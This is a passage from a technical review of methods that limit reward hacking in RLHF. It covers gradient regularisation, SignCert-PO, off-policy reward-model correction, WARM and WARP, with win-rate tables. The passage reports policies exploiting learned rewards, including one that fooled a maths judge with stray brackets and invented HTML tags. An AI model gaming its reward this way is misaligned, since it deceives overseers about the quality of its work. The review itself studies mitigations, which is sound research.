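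The comparison with PPO and KL used the same reward model throughout, so it isolates the effect of the policy constraint. It doesn't show whether training the reward model to predict tokens also made that model harder to exploit. Testing this would require running the same policy constraint with and without the token-prediction term in the reward model's loss.

### Favouring flat regions of the reward

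Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the policy to where the reward model is accurate without measuring the distance from any data. They expect hacks to lie on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a slight change in the response would lower the score a great deal. True quality seldom changes that abruptly. Their method therefore maximises

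J − c ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average learned reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and c sets the strength.

The gradient is zero at the exact top of a peak, however sharp, but training moves in noisy steps and rarely sits there. Take a single weight w and a reward of −½kw², which peaks at w = 0. At w = 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.01 if k is 1 and 100 if k is 100, so the penalty strongly favours the flatter peak. To follow the penalised objective, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In one maths experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the responses.

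Ackermann and colleagues support the link between sharpness and error with an inequality. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5 points, but the learned rewards differ by more than 3. The learned reward must then be wrong about the pair. If 10 per cent of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

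2 · (σ(3) − σ(0.5))² · 0.1 ≈ 0.022.

Removing sharp pairs removes this source of error, but the inequality does not cover errors on a plateau. The rest of the argument also assumes that the policy's actions are continuous and normally distributed, and text does not meet that assumption.

In the main RLHF test, the team used AlpacaFarm prompts and Qwen2.5 policies, tuned the strength of each method, and stopped runs early based on the training win rate. The table shows percentage win rates against reference answers.

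| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| RL without regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, though its lead over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, so any bias it has would count as quality.

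Reference resets, which periodically replace the SFT model in the KL penalty with the current policy, did better on Reddit summaries. They raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen policy, but made no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the learned reward around the policy became flatter and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. None of the fixed KL coefficients the team tried worked as well as resets, which supports their view that resets do more than loosen the penalty.

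The benefit of gradient regularisation depended on the reward model. The team repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with new SFT and reward models. Gradient regularisation had its clearest lead when the reward model was weaker, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. Three reward models are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the results for InfoRM and KL.

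Gradient regularisation also helped when a language model judge provided the reward. A half-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a judge of its maths answers by using stray brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The policy's actual accuracy was 20.7 per cent without regularisation, 24.2 per cent with a KL penalty and 41.0 per cent with gradient regularisation.

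The obvious weakness of gradient regularisation is reward hacking on a plateau, where the reward stays high over a broad range of responses. This may happen if a reward model gives high scores to lists or long answers in general. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could even favour wrong answers of this kind, though they did not see it happen. An information bottleneck might complement the method if it removed such broad biases, but nobody seems to have tried the combination.

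### Discounting updates that could reverse

SignCert-PO, the method from Ono and colleagues, checks whether a small change in the reward model's final layer could reverse an update to the policy. The method adjusts the strength ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses, 40 per cent in one set of experiments, fall below the limit and have their updates reversed.

Reversing the sign of an advantage can also make unusual responses with low rewards more likely. If a response has an advantage of −0.1 and its features lie 10 units from the group's average, an ε of 0.02 changes the advantage to 0.1, so training encourages a response that scored below average. IBL would lower its reward instead. SignCert-PO therefore treats the reward model's ranking of unusual responses as less reliable, but doesn't push the policy away from them in general.

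Ono and colleagues consider a separate worst case for each response because a single worst-case reward model for the whole policy, as in AdvPO, can't single out unreliable responses. Its correction depends only on the average features of the policy's responses. They list as a limitation that separate worst cases make their method more conservative than a shared one would, and they leave the analysis of a shared version to future work.

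The reward model stayed more accurate under SignCert-PO. On Reddit summaries, its accuracy on the policy's own responses stayed near 60 per cent, but dropped towards 50 per cent with the baseline, a KL-penalised variant of GRPO. The measure of robustness uses only the final layer, but when the team disturbed all the weights, its rank correlation with how often an advantage kept its sign was 0.72. This shows that the sign is stable, but not that it is correct. In a separate check, responses with more robust signs also agreed with the gold model more often.

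The same experiments independently test conservative ensembles and BSPO. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers. The ensemble uses the variance penalty.

| Task and policy | Baseline | Ensemble | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
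| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The ensemble beats the baseline only on AlpacaFarm, and BSPO does much worse than the baseline on summaries with the two larger policies. Neither method is as reliable here as in the papers that introduced it. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total number of parameters comparable, and Coste and colleagues had found three too few. Many of the ensemble and BSPO figures also come from a single run.

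The strength of the baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Ackermann and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Ono's, trained the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task with the same gold model. Their KL-penalised GRPO won 62.2 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 21.0 for Ono and colleagues' baseline and 60.0 for SignCert-PO. The two papers may differ in preference data, penalty strength and length of training, so the figures don't show which method is better. They do suggest that a well-chosen KL penalty can close a gap as large as the one between Ono and colleagues' baseline and SignCert-PO.

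SignCert-PO's advantage over the baseline was also largest with 116,000 comparisons, the smallest number tested, and shrank as the reward model was trained on more. Ono and colleagues report that their method can be combined with methods that change the reward model. Like gradient regularisation, it would probably help less when the reward model is already reliable.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

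The methods so far leave the reward model fixed during RL. Off-policy corrected reward modelling, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama introduced in 2025, retrains it at intervals on the original comparisons and gives more weight to those that resemble the policy's current responses. It needs no new labels. The standard weight for a pair of SFT responses is

[π(y₁ | x) / π_SFT(y₁ | x)] · [π(y₂ | x) / π_SFT(y₂ | x)].

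If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's Bradley–Terry loss is multiplied by 20.

In the earlier example, the hack has an SFT probability of 0.001, so about 200 of 100,000 comparisons of SFT responses pair it with an ordinary answer. They make up 0.2 per cent of the data, so a reward model can get them wrong with little increase in its training loss. When the hack has taken 96 per cent of the policy's probability, these pairs carry about 98 per cent of the total weight, if no pair contains two hacks. Retraining then forces the reward model to fit them, and the hack loses its high score if labellers disliked it.

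However, the correction now rests on 200 labels, so a few mistaken ones would matter. If a hack had a probability of one in a million, the data would most likely contain no example of it, and reweighting couldn't help. A KL penalty can limit both problems by keeping the policy's probabilities close enough to the SFT model's for the weights to stay moderate. A better reward model can't replace the policy constraint here, because the constraint keeps the old comparisons relevant to the responses the policy now writes.

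Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama report that their correction produces more accurate reward models and better final policies than standard RLHF. An information bottleneck discards details that don't help predict the labels on average, whereas their correction reweights the comparisons in that average, so a detail that hardly mattered for SFT responses can become worth keeping. Training InfoRM with these weights would be a natural way to combine the two methods, but the latent space would then change with each correction, and IBL would need a new mean and covariance.

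### Averaging weights on both sides

WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into a single network. This gives some of the benefit of an ensemble but requires running only one model. For example, if three reward models have weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on an informative feature, and 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 on an accidental one, the averages are 0.8 and 0, so the accidental feature no longer affects the reward. If all three also have positive weights on length, of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the bias towards length remains.

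Averaging works only if the networks start from the same pretrained model, because the weights of independently pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. WARM therefore can't use the differences in pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more robust. It also produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. In Ramé and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model.

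WARP, from many of the same researchers, applies averaging to the policy in three steps:

1. During RL, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own earlier weights.
2. After several separate RL runs, the method merges the resulting policies.
3. It then moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model and can use the result to begin another round.

The moving average lets the policy move further from the starting model than a fixed reference would, and the third step moves it back towards that model. This step constrains the policy, but it acts on the weights after training rather than on the reward during training. Ramé and colleagues found that WARP gave a higher reward for the same divergence from the starting model. A higher learned reward doesn't by itself establish higher true quality.

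Google used both methods in a released model. The Gemma 3 technical report (2025) says that the RL stage builds on improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. The rewards included code execution results, checks of mathematical answers, and scores from averaged reward models trained on human feedback. None of the report's ablations removes WARM or WARP, so we can't tell from the benchmark scores what either contributed or whether WARP still helped once WARM was in place.

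Other laboratory reports that Ackermann and colleagues cite cover only the policy side. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo reports describe dropping the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, while a Kimi report describes keeping it for stability. To separate the effect of averaging reward models from that of averaging policies, a laboratory would have to train four policies, one for each combination of reward model (single or averaged) and policy constraint (an ordinary KL penalty or WARP).
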